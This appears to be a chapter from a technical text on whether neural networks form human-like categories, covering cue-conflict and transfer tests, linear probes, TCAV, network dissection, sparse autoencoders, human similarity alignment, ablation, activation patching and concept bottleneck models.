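A cue-conflict image combines features from two categories, such as the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A network that labels this image "cat" is relying on shape, while one that labels it "elephant" is relying on texture. Tartaglini and colleagues recount that studies from around 2019 found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet often relied on texture over shape. The networks could still perform well because, as Funke and colleagues note, either kind of feature is enough for high accuracy on ImageNet. One remedy was to repaint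 the training photographs in different styles, so that the original texture no longer reliably indicated the category.

Tartaglini and colleagues tested models on same/different pairs that matched in some features but not others. In training, objects in a "same" pair matched in shape, color and texture, and objects in a "different" pair differed in all three, so the feedback didn't determine how to classify partial matches. A transformer trained from random weights relied on color, and classified 86 percent of pairs that matched only in color as "same". The CLIP transformer classified 89 percent of pairs that matched in color and texture but not in shape as "same". After training on plain gray shapes, it did so only 2 percent of the time.

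More recently, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined whether transformers separate objects from their background by shape. Linear probes still found the objects when random textures replaced the original ones, and did so reliably for most of the networks. The result held for networks trained with labels, without labels and with captions, so the old description of neural networks as mainly texture-driven no longer fits. But this shows only that information about shape is available inside the networks, not that they would choose "cat" over "elephant".

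Current models still have trouble with some shapes. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can combine local cues into a whole figure. On one set of 60 items, three models, including GPT-5.5, were right on 18 to 30 percent, while the two people who answered the same questions averaged 67 percent.

Relations can conflict with objects in the same way. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two example images and gave both the same label, such as "QQQ". Each image might contain a small object, a large one and another small one. The model then had to choose which of two new images was also a QQQ. One had the same pattern made of new objects, and the other had the old objects in a different pattern. Neither choice is wrong, so the test measures a preference. Young children tend to match the objects, while adults tend to match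 the relation. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relation every time, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 43 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 32 percent.

When Minegishi and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, Haiku's figure rose to 100 percent and GPT-5.4-mini's to 83 percent. The smaller models could therefore already find the relation, but they relied on it less when they answered directly. But these models learned from huge amounts of text and images, so their success does not show that feedback on a sorting task alone would produce the same preference.

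### What a transfer test must hold fixed

A transfer test should change the feature that a rival rule depends on and keep the rest of the images, the question and the learner's training the same. The form of the answer can also affect the results. Minegishi and colleagues swapped the order of the two choices and averaged the results because some models were biased toward answering "A".

Comparisons with people need equivalent conditions as well. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognize the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognized it fell by 0.71 on average, while the recognition rate of computer models fell by only 0.14 on the same crops. Ullman's group concluded that the models lacked something essential to human recognition. But the group had chosen the crops at the limit of what people could recognize. When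 Funke and colleagues instead used the smallest crops that a network could recognize, the network's drop was 0.99.

Another experiment by Funke and colleagues shows that even a well-matched test can be hard to interpret. They trained ResNet-50 to tell closed lines from open ones. Each image had one line of three to nine straight segments, surrounded by shorter stray lines. The network reached 99.95 percent accuracy, compared with 88 percent for people. It also did well on some new kinds of images, such as those with curved lines, but its accuracy fell to around chance when the lines changed in width or color. People did just as well with white lines as with black ones.

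Every line in training was black, so the feedback did not teach the network to ignore color. The failure shows that the network's rule was narrower than the human one, but the rule may still have depended on whether a line was closed. The failure therefore does not show that the network had no concept of a closed line.

ResNet-50's successes were also hard to interpret. Funke and colleagues trained a second network that could use only 33-pixel-wide patches of the image, and so could not follow a line all the way around. It still scored close to 90 percent. The stray lines never had segments shorter than 32 pixels, so a loose end on a short segment meant that the main line was open. When the researchers added stray lines with short segments, the patch network failed, but ResNet-50 still did well. ResNet-50 had evidently not relied on short loose ends, but the test could not show what it had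 used instead.

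## Reading concepts from a network's hidden layers

The transfer tests recorded only ResNet-50's answers, so they could not show what it used to tell closed lines from open ones. Its hidden layers contain more information. Researchers can run images through a trained network without changing its weights, save the activations from each image, and search them for a particular concept.

### Linear probes

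The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of one layer. It computes p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the list of activations for an image, w contains one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the total into a probability. The four-pixel cat image from earlier produced the activations (1.5, 0). A probe for "furry" with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1 would compute 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

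Training a probe takes four steps:

1. The researcher labels a set of images for the concept, for example as furry or not furry.
2. She runs them through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and saves the activations.
3. She fits w and b to some of the images by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, usually with a penalty on large weights.
4. She measures the probe's accuracy on the remaining images.

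The probe has to be simple because a complicated one could do the recognition itself. A deep network trained on raw pixels can learn to detect fur, but this shows nothing about any other network. A hidden layer can't contain information that was missing from the image, so a successful linear probe shows that the layer holds the information in a form that a weighted sum can read. The next layer also computes weighted sums, so it could use the same information, though the probe doesn't show that it does.

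### How much the probe learns by itself

A linear probe can still memorize many labels. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 activations per image, and a probe with that many weights can fit almost any labels for 2,048 images, even random ones. Testing on new images exposes this memorization, unless they share a feature with the training images that the probe could have memorized instead of the concept.

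Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes on language models. Suppose a probe has to identify a word's part of speech from the network's activations. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it in all sentences, so "cat" might always count as a verb. The network had no reason to learn these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the property, while low selectivity leaves this uncertain.

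The check assumes that the representation does not help with the control task, which may be wrong. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts a language model. The probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper had suggested the opposite. A representation that makes it easy to tell which word is present also makes it easy to learn any tag attached to that word. The same would happen with images if a researcher gave each dog breed a random label and the network already represented breeds distinctly.

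*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that such control tasks can differ from real ones. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but its control tag never changes, so the best strategy for the control task is to memorize each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how few bits are needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule gets a worse result, even if it ends up accurate.

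Researchers still use control tasks, now often designed to test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

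### From example images to a TCAV score

A probe tests whether a layer contains a concept but does not relate the concept to the network's classes. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced a method that does, called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To test how stripes affect the score for "zebra", a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. She collects images with stripes and random images without them.
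2. She trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer.
3. She takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the sets, pointing towards the striped images. This is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each zebra image, she calculates how fast the zebra score s would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. This rate is the directional derivative ∇s · v, where ∇s lists how fast the score changes with each activation.
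5. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which the rate is positive.

Suppose the layer has two units, with activations a₁ and a₂, and the classifier's weights are 4 and 3. Scaling the weights to length 1 gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The next layer computes max(0, a₁ − 1) and max(0, a₂ − 1), and the zebra score is twice the first result minus the second. The table shows four zebra images.

| Activations | Change in score per unit of a₁ and a₂ | Directional derivative |
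|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| (2, 0.5) | (2, 0) | 1.6 |
| (3, 3) | (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |
| (0, 3) | (0, −1) | −0.6 |

Three of the four rates are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on the sign of each rate, so a rate of 0.001 would have counted as much as 1.6. At the last hidden layer, the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, because the class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations and the rate is therefore the same for every image. Even a meaningless direction gets a score, so researchers compare the concept's score with scores for directions learned from random images.

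Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes Kim's findings that one network's score for fire engines depended on red, yellow and blue, and that another network associated aprons with women. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, reports that the linear classifiers were accurate for colors and shapes in early layers and became more accurate for more complex concepts, such as gender, in later layers. He also notes that TCAV can detect only concepts that a linear boundary separates.

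### Matching single units to labeled regions

López-Rubio's argument about units for beds and trees relied on work by David Bau and colleagues, who in 2017 developed a way to score how well a unit matches a concept. Their method, network dissection, compares the regions where a unit responds most strongly with the regions people have outlined for a concept. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU, which is the area both regions cover divided by the area at least one covers. If a unit's region covers 40 pixels, the outlined airplane covers 60 and they share 20, the IoU is 20/80, or 0.25.

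Freiesleben finds the results unimpressive. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04, and the best units they show reached only about 0.30. In ResNet, the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units passed the threshold for any concept. About three quarters of the concepts matched no unit, and "airplane" matched up to 37 units.

The threshold of 0.04 is low. Two regions of equal size with that score share less than 8 percent of their area. An IoU of 0.30 is a closer match than it may seem, since two equal regions with that score share 46 percent. The measure also penalizes units that respond to part of an object. If a unit marks 10 pixels, all on the nose of an airplane that covers 100, its IoU is 0.10, even though it responded only to the airplane. A low score can therefore mean that a unit detects something smaller than the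 labeled concept.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether concepts tend to line up with single units. They rotated the activations, which replaces each unit with a mixture of several and loses no information, and the matches with labeled concepts became weaker. Rotation should have made no difference if concepts had no such tendency, so the tendency is real but falls far short of one unit per concept. The identifiability theorems don't predict this tendency for ordinary networks.

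Feature visualization generates an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, without using labels. Freiesleben describes a unit for which three slightly different runs produced images resembling cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Researchers call such units polysemantic. The unit may instead respond to something all three have in common that people don't notice.

### Sparse autoencoders

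Polysemantic units may arise because networks represent more concepts than they have units, giving each concept its own direction across many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to find these directions without a list of concepts. It converts the activations h into a longer list of numbers z, none of them negative and most of them zero, then rebuilds h as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each d is a learned direction. Training minimizes ‖h − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ. The first term measures the error in rebuilding h, and the second favors using few directions.

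For example, two units can represent three directions: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for bees. A picture with a cat and a car, each at strength 1, produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). The code (1, 1, 0) reproduces these exactly, but so does (2, 2, 1), because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. The penalty favors the first code because its entries sum to 2, while those of the second sum to 5. If images often contained all three things, the method would mistake some of those images for others. Zhou and Klindt's proof about mixed variables has a similar condition.

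Researchers developed sparse autoencoders mainly for language models and have since trained them on vision models such as CLIP. They are useful for studying categories because they can find a grouping nobody thought to test for. But a low reconstruction error shows only that the directions they find describe the activations well. Someone still has to look at the images that activate a direction most and decide what to call it.

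### Which concept do the examples specify?

Räz objects that all these methods specify or recognize a concept through a limited set of examples, which never determines which concept it is. As the example of creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys showed, even a complete extension doesn't determine the concept, and a researcher's examples cover much less than that. Freiesleben illustrates the problem with basketballs. If they are the only orange things in the example images, a vector computed for "basketball" might be a vector for "orange". A high TCAV score would then reflect the importance of a color.

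Methods that start from a fixed list of concepts can also fail because the right concept isn't on the list. Network dissection picks the best match among the concepts that people have outlined, so if a unit responds to something else, the method can only give it a wrong name. Räz compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, which holds that the best available explanation may still be false if the true one is not among those considered. Letting people inspect the images freely avoids the list, but the same images can still fit more than one concept, since a plane is also a tube with wings.

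He proposes combining methods that work differently. TCAV depends on example sets and feature visualization depends on optimization, so if both point to basketballs, a shared mistake is less likely. He also suggests using synthetic data in which researchers label intermediate concepts, such as paws and fur, as well as the animals. He expects only partial success, since the combination can be no better than its component methods.

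In practice, the objection works much like the problem of rival rules in transfer tests, and a researcher can respond in the same way, by adding oranges and traffic cones to the counterexamples and gray basketballs to the examples. A vector for "orange" would then no longer separate the two sets. This excludes only the rivals she has thought of, but the same limit applies when we attribute concepts to people. Räz borrows his argument from W. V. Quine, who wrote about the indeterminacy of reference in translating the speech of people whose language nobody else knew. If underdetermination by examples ruled out concepts in networks, it would be hard to see how we could attribute concepts to one another. Underdetermination is still a good reason to report which counterexamples a study used.

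### Human concepts, but rarely in single units

Freiesleben reviews the evidence on whether networks learn human concepts and whether they store each one in a single unit. Researchers often conflate these two claims. In Freiesleben's account, part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or changing it alters the predictions that should depend on the concept.

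Freiesleben finds mixed evidence for the first claim. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one task to another with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only patterns peculiar to the first data set. TCAV results also suggest that some of what networks learn corresponds to concepts people have. Adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no change, count against the claim. In a well-known case, a network labeled a picture of a panda as a gibbon after researchers added faint noise. Freiesleben follows a 2019 analysis by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who concluded that networks also learn features that reliably predict the class but that people don't use, such as fine textures. He thinks networks probably learn both these features and human concepts.

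He considers the evidence for concepts in single units very weak. Besides the low overlap scores, he cites experiments in which Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos added a term to the loss that controlled how strongly units specialized in particular classes. Discouraging specialization sometimes improved accuracy, and encouraging it reduced accuracy. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, add that common training techniques work against single-unit concepts. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training, so a network that kept "wing" in one unit would often have to do without it. They also argue that people share concepts partly because they need to communicate, and that classifiers have no such need.

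Freiesleben and Räz largely agree, although Freiesleben presents Räz as finding the evidence for single-unit concepts compelling. This seems to be a misreading, since Räz writes that concepts have distributed representations and calls the existing methods unreliable. The weak evidence for single-unit concepts doesn't count against categories, because a direction across 2,048 units can group things as well as a single unit can. Concept vectors and linear probes are used to find such directions.

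### The odd-one-out task

The methods so far look for one concept at a time, but another approach compares how a network and people arrange many things at once. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others, so the remaining two count as the most similar pair. The choice is easy with a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million such choices from 5,301 online workers, using pictures of 1,854 kinds of objects from the THINGS collection. By asking about each of 1,000 triplets 25 times, they estimated that even a perfect predictor could match only 67.22 percent of the choices, while guessing would match a third.

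In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) gave the same task to dozens of networks. They measured the similarity of each pair of pictures by the cosine of the angle between their activations, and took the picture outside the most similar pair as the network's choice. Suppose one unit responds weakly to animals and another strongly to green textures, so a lizard produces (1, 3), a leaf (0, 3) and a dog (1, 0). The cosine is 0.95 for lizard and leaf and 0.32 for lizard and dog, so the network's odd one out is the dog, while most people would probably pick the leaf.

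The activations still contain the information needed for the human answer. If the first number is multiplied by 4, the lizard becomes (4, 3) and the dog (4, 0). The cosine for lizard and dog is then 0.8, the cosine for lizard and leaf falls to 0.6, and the leaf is the odd one out. Muttenthaler and colleagues used the human choices to learn a transformation of this kind for each network, a matrix W that could stretch and mix the activations but not apply any nonlinear step. They tested it on triplets of objects that were not used to fit it. The table shows a few of the results.

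| Network | Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Match with people before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 76.9% | 51.0% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet labels | 75.1% | 37.0% | 51.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images with captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | About 3 billion labeled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

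The figures before the transformation come from whichever of two late layers matched people better, while those after it always come from the layer before the output, so the gains are approximate. They are still large enough to show that many networks contain information about how people judge similarity but give it little weight. The transformations also improved the match with two other sets of human judgments, collected by having people arrange pictures on a screen. For most networks, a linear regression recovered fairly well the properties that mattered most to people's choices, but it did worse on less important ones, such as whether an object had to do with sports or royalty.

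Accuracy on ImageNet was only weakly correlated with the match with people, at 0.10 before the transformation and 0.22 after it. EfficientNet B7, with 84.1 percent accuracy, reached a match of 52.4 percent after the transformation, slightly less than the much older and less accurate AlexNet. The size and design of the network had little effect on the match, but the training data and the loss function had a large effect. This would be expected if labels don't indicate which classes resemble each other. The loss is the same whether a network places lizards near dogs or near leaves, as long as it keeps all three apart.

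The choice of layer can affect such comparisons. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, the final layer matched human behavior best in every convolutional network, but the middle layers matched it best in vision transformers trained on images with text. Reading only the last layer of such a transformer would therefore underestimate how well it matches human behavior.

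### Similar labels for different properties

A network's similarity judgments can also match people's overall but depend on different properties. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) studied VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels. They generated 20 million odd-one-out choices from its activations, then looked for a small set of properties that would explain those choices and another that would explain 4.7 million human choices. They found 70 properties for the network and 68 for people.

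The network's properties looked sensible, but a direct comparison showed that they resembled people's less closely than their names suggested. The names, such as "food", "round" and "green", came from people who viewed the highest-scoring pictures for each property, and computer-generated images designed to score high on a property usually fitted its name. In one closely matched pair, both properties seemed to be about animals, but the human one was high for animals throughout, while the network's was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. Overall, the network relied more on visual properties than people did, and less on what things are. The pairwise similarities for people and the network had a correlation of 0.55.

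This is direct evidence for Räz's worry. The top pictures and the generated images both suggested "animal", so combining the two methods would have strengthened the wrong conclusion. The researchers found the error only when they looked at pictures on which the network and people disagreed.

### Adding human similarity to a network

Later work used human judgments to change the networks. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) first fitted a linear transformation to a large vision model to match people's odd-one-out choices. The resulting "teacher" model matched 61.7 percent of those choices. The researchers then used it to pick the odd one out in a very large number of triplets of ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuned other networks to reproduce its choices and their uncertainty.

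They tested the networks on three kinds of triplets. Some contained broadly different things, some contained things from a single category, and some had two pictures from one category and a third from another. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Kind of triplet | Networks before | Networks after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
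| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Across a category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

A vision transformer trained as an ordinary classifier scored 36.1 percent, barely better than guessing. Such classifiers were close to the human level at category boundaries, so the label feedback had taught them to separate categories but had taught them little about how broad groups relate. One of them placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colors, textures or backgrounds. After fine-tuning, lizards moved closer to other animals. A network can exceed the human figure in the table because its answers are compared with the majority's, and individual people often differ from the majority.

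The new arrangement also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons with only one labeled example per class, and all the networks did better on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. This supports the view that relations between categories matter for generalization. But the relations came from people, through the teacher, so the result does not show that label feedback would ever have produced them.

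### Cats, dogs and cars in activation space

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (September 2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, examined the last hidden layer of two unmodified classifiers trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2. For each concept, they averaged each unit's activation over 100 images and divided it by the total across units to get a "blueprint" of how activity is typically spread. They then measured how far a new image departed from the blueprint using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(k) ln(P(k)/Q(k)), where P(k) is unit k's share of the activity for the image and Q(k) is its share in the blueprint.

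With three units, an image might have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its divergence is 0.04 from a blueprint of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.90 from a blueprint of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the first blueprint is clearly the better fit.

In both networks, images of cats, dogs and cars were closest to the blueprint of their own class, and cats and dogs were closer to each other than to cars. Microscope pictures and rangoli (Indian floor decorations), which aren't ImageNet classes, varied much more among themselves. Pictures of roads in Turkey differed from a blueprint of Indian roads, but standing cats fitted a blueprint of sleeping cats about as well as other sleeping cats did. The networks therefore treat cats alike despite at least one difference that is irrelevant to the label, as a category requires.

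The evidence that the networks arrange categories by meaning is weaker. Cats and dogs look more alike than either looks like a car, and the study did not check whether the raw pixels would give the same order. The cat and dog pictures also came from one data set and the cars from another. The two sets of road pictures also had different sources, so part of the difference between them might be due to cameras or cropping rather than the roads.

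Ponde and colleagues then tested sentences, using the language models GPT-OSS-20B and BERT. They divided the average distance between two groups of sentences by the average distance within the groups, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. For computer science and Shakespeare, the ratio was 1.41 in GPT-OSS and 1.49 in BERT. For two branches of computer science, it was 1.36 in GPT-OSS and 1.51 in BERT, so only GPT-OSS placed the more closely related subjects closer together. For hateful and other tweets about the 2020 US election, the ratio was 1.01 in both models. Asking the models to classify the tweets did not produce a separation, and the spread of the two groups showed no reliable difference in BERT and a marginal one in GPT-OSS.

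The researchers conclude that the distinction collapses inside the models, though they accept that a classifier might still learn it. A calculation shows how easily that could happen. Suppose two groups of sentences vary randomly in 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and their averages differ by 4 in a single dimension. The ratio of distances would be about 1.004, which looks like no separation, but a linear probe that found this dimension could sort 98 percent of the sentences correctly.

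## Whether the classifier uses the concepts found inside it

A probe can detect a concept that the network never uses, such as brightness in a picture classifier whose output doesn't depend on it. Ablation tests directly whether the network uses the concept. The researcher removes the concept from the activations, runs the rest of the network, and checks whether the answer changes.

### Subtracting a direction

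Suppose a layer has two units, a picture produces the activations (2, 1), and a probe's direction for "furry" is (0.6, 0.8). The picture's furriness is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activations leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a furriness of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the probe can no longer detect the fur.

The effect on a class score depends on the next layer's weights. If they are 1 and 1, the score falls from 3 to 0.2. If they are 4 and −3, the score stays at 5. The probe works equally well in both cases, but only the network with weights of 1 and 1 uses furriness.

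*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses this kind of subtraction to find out which concepts a classifier uses to distinguish two similar classes, such as beagles and English foxhounds. Removing almost any direction disturbs a network a little, so researchers usually compare the effect with that of removing random concepts. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) made this comparison with CLIP, which can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes. Removing the ten most influential concepts changed the answer for 845 of 5,000 photographs, while removing ten random concepts changed it for 70. CLIP evidently uses some of these concepts, although most of its answers stayed the same without them.

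### Eighteen invented classes

Lovering and Pavlick tested ablation on a task where they knew which concepts defined each class. They generated images of 18 classes with made-up names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two strokes (clean or fuzzy). A dax, for example, consisted of ovals with clean edges in a horizontal layout.

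Lovering and Pavlick compared five networks. Three were pretrained: a residual network trained on ImageNet, and a residual network and a vision transformer from CLIP. The other two, a residual network and a small convolutional network, started from random weights and learned only from the new images, 1,000 per class. On top of each network, they trained a linear classifier to name the class and linear probes to identify the layout, shape and stroke. They then ran four tests based on Fodor's conditions.

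Lovering and Pavlick tested whether the networks used the intended features by drawing sets of images that were identical except for layout, shape or stroke. The networks named about 98 percent of the classes correctly. When 150 online workers saw three examples of each class, their majority answer was right only 63 percent of the time, partly because clean and fuzzy edges were hard to tell apart.

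Accuracy fell when color also predicted the class in training. When 99 percent of the training images in each class had that class's color, the pretrained networks still got about 75 percent right on images where the colors no longer matched, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. Even when color had predicted the class perfectly, they used the intended features about half the time. The networks trained from scratch did worse, so pretraining seems to have biased the networks toward shape over color.

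Another test measured whether probes trained to recognize a concept in some combinations could recognize it in others. For example, a probe might be trained to recognize layouts using only clean ovals, then tested on fuzzy rectangles. Probes trained on such a narrow set were right about 75 percent of the time on unseen combinations, compared with 33 percent by guessing for layout or shape and 50 percent for stroke. They did better when trained on 15 classes and tested on only three new ones.

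For the remaining tests, Lovering and Pavlick removed concepts with a method called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, removes the direction the classifier used, and can repeat this on what is left. After one round, the probes for the removed property performed close to chance, while those for the other two properties mostly stayed accurate. Removing layout sometimes damaged information about shape or stroke, mainly when the method had learned from few combinations.

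Finally, Lovering and Pavlick tested whether removing a property affected the class names the networks gave. A network without layout information should still recognize clean ovals but have to guess which of three layouts they are in, so it should get the layout right only a third of the time. But all five networks remained far above chance on whichever property had been removed. Further rounds of removal lowered accuracy on all the properties, including those the method was supposed to leave intact.

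### Why the removal had so little effect

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may have a separate code for each combination of concepts. An image of a dax would then activate codes for "oval" and "horizontal" as well as one for "horizontal clean ovals", but the class name would depend only on the code for the combination. This could still meet Fodor's requirement if that code came from the codes for its parts, but the test doesn't show whether it did.

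The ablation method may also be at fault, since it removes only what a linear classifier can detect. Suppose two units represent clean ovals as (1, 1), fuzzy ovals as (−1, −1), clean rectangles as (1, −1) and fuzzy rectangles as (−1, 1). The two kinds of oval are at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates ovals from rectangles, and the method finds no direction to remove. But the network can distinguish all four corners using linear class scores. A network that had this code as well as an ordinary direction for "oval" would pass the test of separate removal and fail the causal one.

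An even simpler possibility is that the class predictor relied on a second direction that also carried the layout. The reported results come from a single round, which removes only the most prominent direction.

To test whether combinations are built from their parts, Lovering and Pavlick trained new classifiers on each layer. These could predict the classes only from layers where probes could also identify the parts, as expected if the classes depend on the parts. The individual mistakes fitted this less well. When the probes misclassified an oval as a rectangle, for example, the class prediction usually did not contain the same mistake, except in the last layer. They consider this inconclusive, because a probe and a classifier that are both guessing will often disagree even if they rely on the same information.

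The study shows that researchers can find a direction for a concept with a probe, and remove it cleanly with ablation, without learning from either step what the class prediction depends on. It doesn't show that the networks lack concepts with causal effects.

### Copying activations between images

In activation patching, a researcher runs two images through the same network, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer changes to match the first. This method doesn't require the researcher to define a concept's direction.

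In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) used it on a vision transformer they had trained to count up to ten black squares and rectangles with 100 percent accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. It also has a CLS token, which collects information from the whole image and supplies the final answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens, and separately copied tokens between images with different counts.

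| Token | Layers | Could a probe read the count? | Did copying the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with an object | Middle | Only weakly | Yes |
| Patch with an object | Final | Yes, with over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, with about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

The most surprising result came from copying the tokens of object patches in the middle layers. Suppose one image contains a square and a rectangle, and another contains only the square. Copying the square's token from the first image to the second replaces a square with a square, yet it changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. The token must have contained information about the rest of the image that the linear probe could barely detect. With more objects, copying often moved the answer only part of the way towards the source image's count, for example from 1 to 2 when the source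 image contained three objects.

Huang and Chang found the same pattern in 20 pairs of images. They tentatively suggest that the CLS token collects information from the patches through the middle layers but stops by the end. The count in the final object patches would then be unused. A researcher who had only probes would have identified these patches as where the network stores the count.

Patching can also miss a concept that the network uses. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied classifiers that relied on misleading cues, such as a water background for identifying water birds. They paired each image with a version that lacked the cue, and kept only pairs in which the cue had raised the score of the predicted class. They then replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free version, one layer at a time.

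If the score is 8 with the cue and 5 without it, and a replacement lowers it to 5.5, the replacement has undone 2.5/3, or 83 percent, of the cue's effect. A replacement that lowers the score only to 7.7 has undone 10 percent. In 86 to 93 percent of pairs, replacements stopped having much effect at some depth, typically about 60 percent of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence had spread to other locations, as expected, since convolution and attention both mix information between locations. A failed ablation in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use a concept.

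Wang and Lu also used their finding to correct the classifiers. They trained a module to rebuild the activations at a layer before the cue's influence had spread, as if the cue were absent. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of bird images, such as water birds on land, rose from 75.8 to 93.8 percent. Someone has to specify where the cue is, so the module can't find an unknown shortcut.

Other recent work compares networks that rely on a shortcut with networks that don't. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a skin-cancer classifier trained on images in which a microscope artifact had become a shortcut for melanoma. The early layers encoded the artifact both in this network and in one trained without the shortcut. The network trained without the shortcut filtered the artifact out in later layers, while the other carried it through to the prediction. *Representation Is Not Reliance* reports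 that patterns one network used as shortcuts were still separable in a network trained without the shortcut. A probe would therefore detect the patterns in both networks without showing which one relied on them. Weakening the image regions that contained the patterns changed how much the predictions relied on them.

### Networks that must predict concepts first

Engineers can build a network that has to use named concepts, instead of searching a finished network for them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one layer to predict the concepts, with one unit for each. The rest of the network computes its answer from these predictions alone. For knee X-rays, the network predicts ten signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then grades the severity of arthritis. For bird photographs, it predicts 112 attributes, such as wing color, and then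 identifies the bird as one of 200 species.

Such a network is trained on human labels for the concepts as well as feedback on its answers, so it can't be evidence that feedback alone produces concepts. But it lets a researcher change one named concept and observe the result. Suppose a network computes severity as 0.2 + 1.0 × bone spurs + 0.8 × narrowing, and predicts 0.9 for spurs and 0.5 for narrowing. The severity is 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.5. If a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image, she can set the spur value to 0, and the severity falls to 0.6.

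Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by inserting the values that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten signs reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested corrections to the relevant concepts in a newer bottleneck model, with changes to random concepts as a control. The model identified 83.2 percent of birds correctly after the corrections, compared with 53.5 percent after the random changes.

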